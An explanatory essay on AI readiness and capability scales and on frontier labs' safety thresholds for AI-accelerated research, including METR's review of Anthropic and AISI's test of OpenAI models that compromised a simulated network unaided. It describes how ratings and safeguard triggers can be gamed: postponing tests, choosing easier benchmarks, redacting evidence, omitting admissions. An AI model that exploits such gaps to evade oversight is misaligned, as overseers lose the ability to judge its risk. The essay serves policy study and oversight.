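An AI system can get worse even if nobody alters it, because it learns its behavior from examples and may fail on inputs that don't resemble them. An unaltered valve that passed its tests last year, by contrast, will probably pass them again. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) describes a project in which software looks for meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. Fireflies near the cameras in Australia and New Zealand cause false detections, and smoke or unusual clouds can also spoil the results. Good results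 at one site are therefore weak evidence that the software will work at another.

Developers also keep changing AI systems after release. Engineers can often repair one part of ordinary software without affecting the rest, but the parts of a learned system are so entangled that a small change can affect all of it. So test results from before an update may not apply afterwards.

The same model can also serve many uses. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) cites a European Commission study that found high readiness only among narrow AI applications. A program that reads postal addresses could reach level 9 while an assistant meant to answer any question stays much lower.

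Systems that act on their own are also harder to rate. Engineers can track a part's size, weight and power use from one level to the next, but the quality of a decision is harder to measure. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out that readiness levels assume a human controller who has values and understands context. An autonomous spacecraft takes over some of the controller's authority, so they rate trust separately from readiness.

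A product's rating can depend heavily on the scale used. In case studies that Vasquez and colleagues cite, commercial products at readiness level 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that also covered data, governance and whether people had good reason to rely on the product.

### Readiness scales for AI

Lavin and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 9. Level 0 is theory, and at level 4 the team tries the method on real data from a possible application. At level 5 researchers hand the work to a product team, a step many projects skip. At level 7 engineers fit it into existing systems, and at level 9 the system is in use and being monitored. They give a whole system the level of its least mature part.

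The scale's most useful feature is the "switchback", a deliberate return to a lower level. A team may step back when it finds a gap while connecting the parts, or when reviewers ask it to. Any change to a system already in use sends it back to level 7 or lower. The meteor team had reached level 8 when it tried a promising way of learning from unlabeled footage. It returned that technique to level 7 for the next version and released the rest on time.

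Under this rule, a chatbot that its developer updates every month could never stay at level 9 for more than a month, which is a fairly accurate description of its maturity. But Lavin and colleagues support the scale only with projects that used it. They don't compare these with similar projects that didn't, so the cases show that teams can follow the process but not that it prevents failures.

Lavin's method also needs access to a team's internal records. In August 2026 Vasquez and colleagues proposed RAIL, a program that assigns a level from a written description alone. It uses a language model in several separate roles:

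1. One copy of the model finds the most realistic setting in which the authors tested their system and proposes a level from 1 to 9.
2. Six more copies each check for one kind of gap, such as poor data or unclear legal rights to use it. Each sets a cap of 9 (no gap), 6 or 4, and has to quote the passage that justifies a lower cap.
3. Ordinary code takes the lowest of these numbers. It also applies a cap of 7 to work in a regulated field without certification.
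4. A final copy reviews everything and can lower the result but not raise it.

RAIL has no accuracy figure because there is no public set of expert-rated AI projects to check it against. Vasquez and colleagues instead ran it on ten graduate theses from one institution and compared its ratings with the same model's single overall judgment of each thesis. The table shows how many theses each method put at each level.

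| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readiness scale, single judgment | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| European AI version, single judgment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| New scale, single judgment | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| New scale, RAIL | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Student theses are rarely working prototypes in real use, so the six ratings of 7 are almost certainly too high. One thesis rated 7 had tested its method on a single object. RAIL's ratings are more plausible, but they differed from a single judgment on the same scale in only two of ten cases. An older assistant for ordinary readiness levels has been compared with experts, matching them on four of eight prototypes and coming within one level on another three.

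RAIL's extra checks can lower a level but never raise it, which guards against inflated ratings but could leave underrated work unnoticed. RAIL also counts an unreported gap as no gap. One thesis on detecting tomatoes dropped from 5 to 4 because its author admitted that the test data were unbalanced. Without that sentence it would have kept the 5, so applicants for funding would soon learn to omit such admissions.

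### Ability is a separate matter

Carmakers rate self-driving features from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the car does. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these autonomy levels from readiness. Adaptive cruise control is a mature product with little autonomy, while a prototype designed to drive itself everywhere would have the highest autonomy level but low readiness.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applies the idea of levels of driving automation to AI in general. It rates systems by how well they perform compared with people, and separately by whether they handle one task or a wide range.

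| Level | Performance | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
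| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Emerging" on this scale is a grade of performance, so ChatGPT could be "emerging" while millions of people were using it. Morris and colleagues based the levels on a system's potential because laws, costs or ethical concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

Morris and colleagues called the ratings approximations and wrote that clear classification would need a standard set of tests, which nobody had built. They also accepted that a general system may perform some tasks at a higher level than its overall rating. Google researchers were still working on the measurement problem in 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposed a list of human mental abilities to test against.

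An overall capability level is of limited use for safety decisions, because a model that is mediocre on average might be very good at something that could cause a disaster. Companies therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of a particular ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or limit use.

### What triggers safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds work differently. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework, and the current version took effect on July 8. The OpenAI column uses "Critical", the top rating in the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. The Google DeepMind column uses the company's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

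| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | An AI agent better than human research scientists, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI has been used to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates |
| Evidence needed | Observed or expected | An ability, or an observed pace | An observed effect |
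| What follows | Published risk reports, with outside review | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Tighter security, and a written case that the risk is acceptable before release or large-scale internal use |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in Anthropic's version. The word "expected" allows the company to act before the speed-up appears in its results. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if it reached a threshold, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

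These thresholds also give companies an incentive to rate their models low, because a higher capability level brings costs and scrutiny. The incentive is the opposite in public funding, where a higher readiness level brings money.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Between May and November 2026, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave several different accounts of how close the company was.

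| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May | METR, on Anthropic's February risk report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research |
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | The central estimate is just below 2, and exceeding 2 is plausible |
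| November 5 | METR | Progress is about twice as fast, and the July 15 models may already have met the threshold |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic, in a securities filing | The company has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

In its May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. By August the disagreement was narrower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two", which could also describe a speed-up of 1.2.

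In its defense, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The dispute was over whether the warning was already due.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main public measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had met a threshold of 2 depends on how one interprets the interval.

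| Rule | Figure that counts | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must reach 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The company must be confident of exceeding 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The company must be unable to rule out 2 | 2.8 | Yes |

The third rule is the most cautious and seems right for an early warning. But the figure also depends on the choice of data. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

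Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the speed-up may be smaller on messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the finding without this caveat, saying that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year earlier.

The second condition, that AI plausibly caused the speed-up, is even harder for outsiders to check. When Claude Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump earlier in the year, Anthropic credited human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence was also the hardest to support in public. For October, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The two statements are compatible, since METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but both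 depend on evidence that readers can't see.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing the methods might bring the feared outcome closer. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

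Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements of November 9 and 10 do not contradict each other, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go. Four days earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, had concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not adopted that view. It said it relied on future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

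### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

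The steady index is better evidence than the 88%. A programmer who approves and corrects every change could still finish far more work in a week than before. The extra code could also go into work that doesn't improve the models.

The two companies' results can both be right, because the companies have different models, staff and amounts of computing power. Google DeepMind's October report is harder to reconcile with a November 29 interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Conditions may have changed within weeks, or he may have been describing the source of the gains rather than their speed. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but under a rule that depends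 on observed effects, the company would have to determine which description is correct.

### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can attack many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave this rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results that it believes support the rating (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). Both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

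The result is limited proof because OpenAI's definition covers many real systems, while this test used one simulated network with nobody actively defending it. A setup mistake also gave the models extra access at the start. However, the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the test was more realistic than many.

The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The results are therefore evidence of the models' ability, which the rating concerns, but not of how well the safeguards protect the public. OpenAI has released both models, so a Critical rating doesn't keep a model off the market, but it does raise the standard its safeguards have to meet.

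The rating also gave little advance warning. No model beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026. A company that waited for that result before starting work on safeguards would have had less than eight months before models beat the hardest test network.

### Acting on results or on forecasts

A trigger based on results is easier to audit, because an outsider can ask for the test. Its main weakness is delay. Suppose AI progress speeds up evenly over a year, from its usual pace to three times that pace. The pace doubles after six months, but the average for the year reaches double the usual pace only at the end, when the actual pace has already tripled. If safeguards take another six months to build, they will be ready a year after the pace doubled.

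Cotra's calculation suggests that even the twofold mark comes late. She treats progress as the product of better methods and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

(0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2

Better methods require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, tripling the output takes nine times as much research labor (3² = 9). Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates about 4 to 9 times as much labor, and perhaps 10 now that the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up from internal models. Self-reports can be badly wrong and the model is crude, but a threshold of "twice as fast" probably describes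 a company whose researchers are already working several times faster.

Outsiders learn about new capabilities later still. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump amid otherwise normal progress, but adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Tests are also becoming a less reliable source of warning, because capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

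A forecast gives a company time to prepare only if it is accurate. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company relying on that estimate would have concluded that it was far from a twofold threshold. A forecast that is too high causes needless delays and costs, and may lead staff to ignore the next warning.

Anthropic's announcement is hard to check for calibration because it gives neither a date nor a probability. Forecasts such as "We expect a 70% chance of twice the usual pace by June 2027" (an invented example) would let outsiders check the company's calibration over time. Because the company has dropped its commitment to pause, a false alarm would do it fairly little harm, but the announcement also provides little protection by itself.

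Both types of trigger let a company keep its capability rating low. It can postpone a test, choose an easier benchmark or wait for more data before accepting a result. With a forecast, it can assume that some bottleneck will slow progress. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The August wording points towards low ratings, but not all the 2026 decisions do. OpenAI gave two of its own models its highest rating, and Anthropic declared its threshold met when it could have kept disputing the 1.9 figure. Other incentives may have contributed, since a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks and can attract investors by claiming rapid progress. Outside review only partly removes the dependence on companies' motives. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it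 needed the company's permission to see the data and to publish what it had seen.
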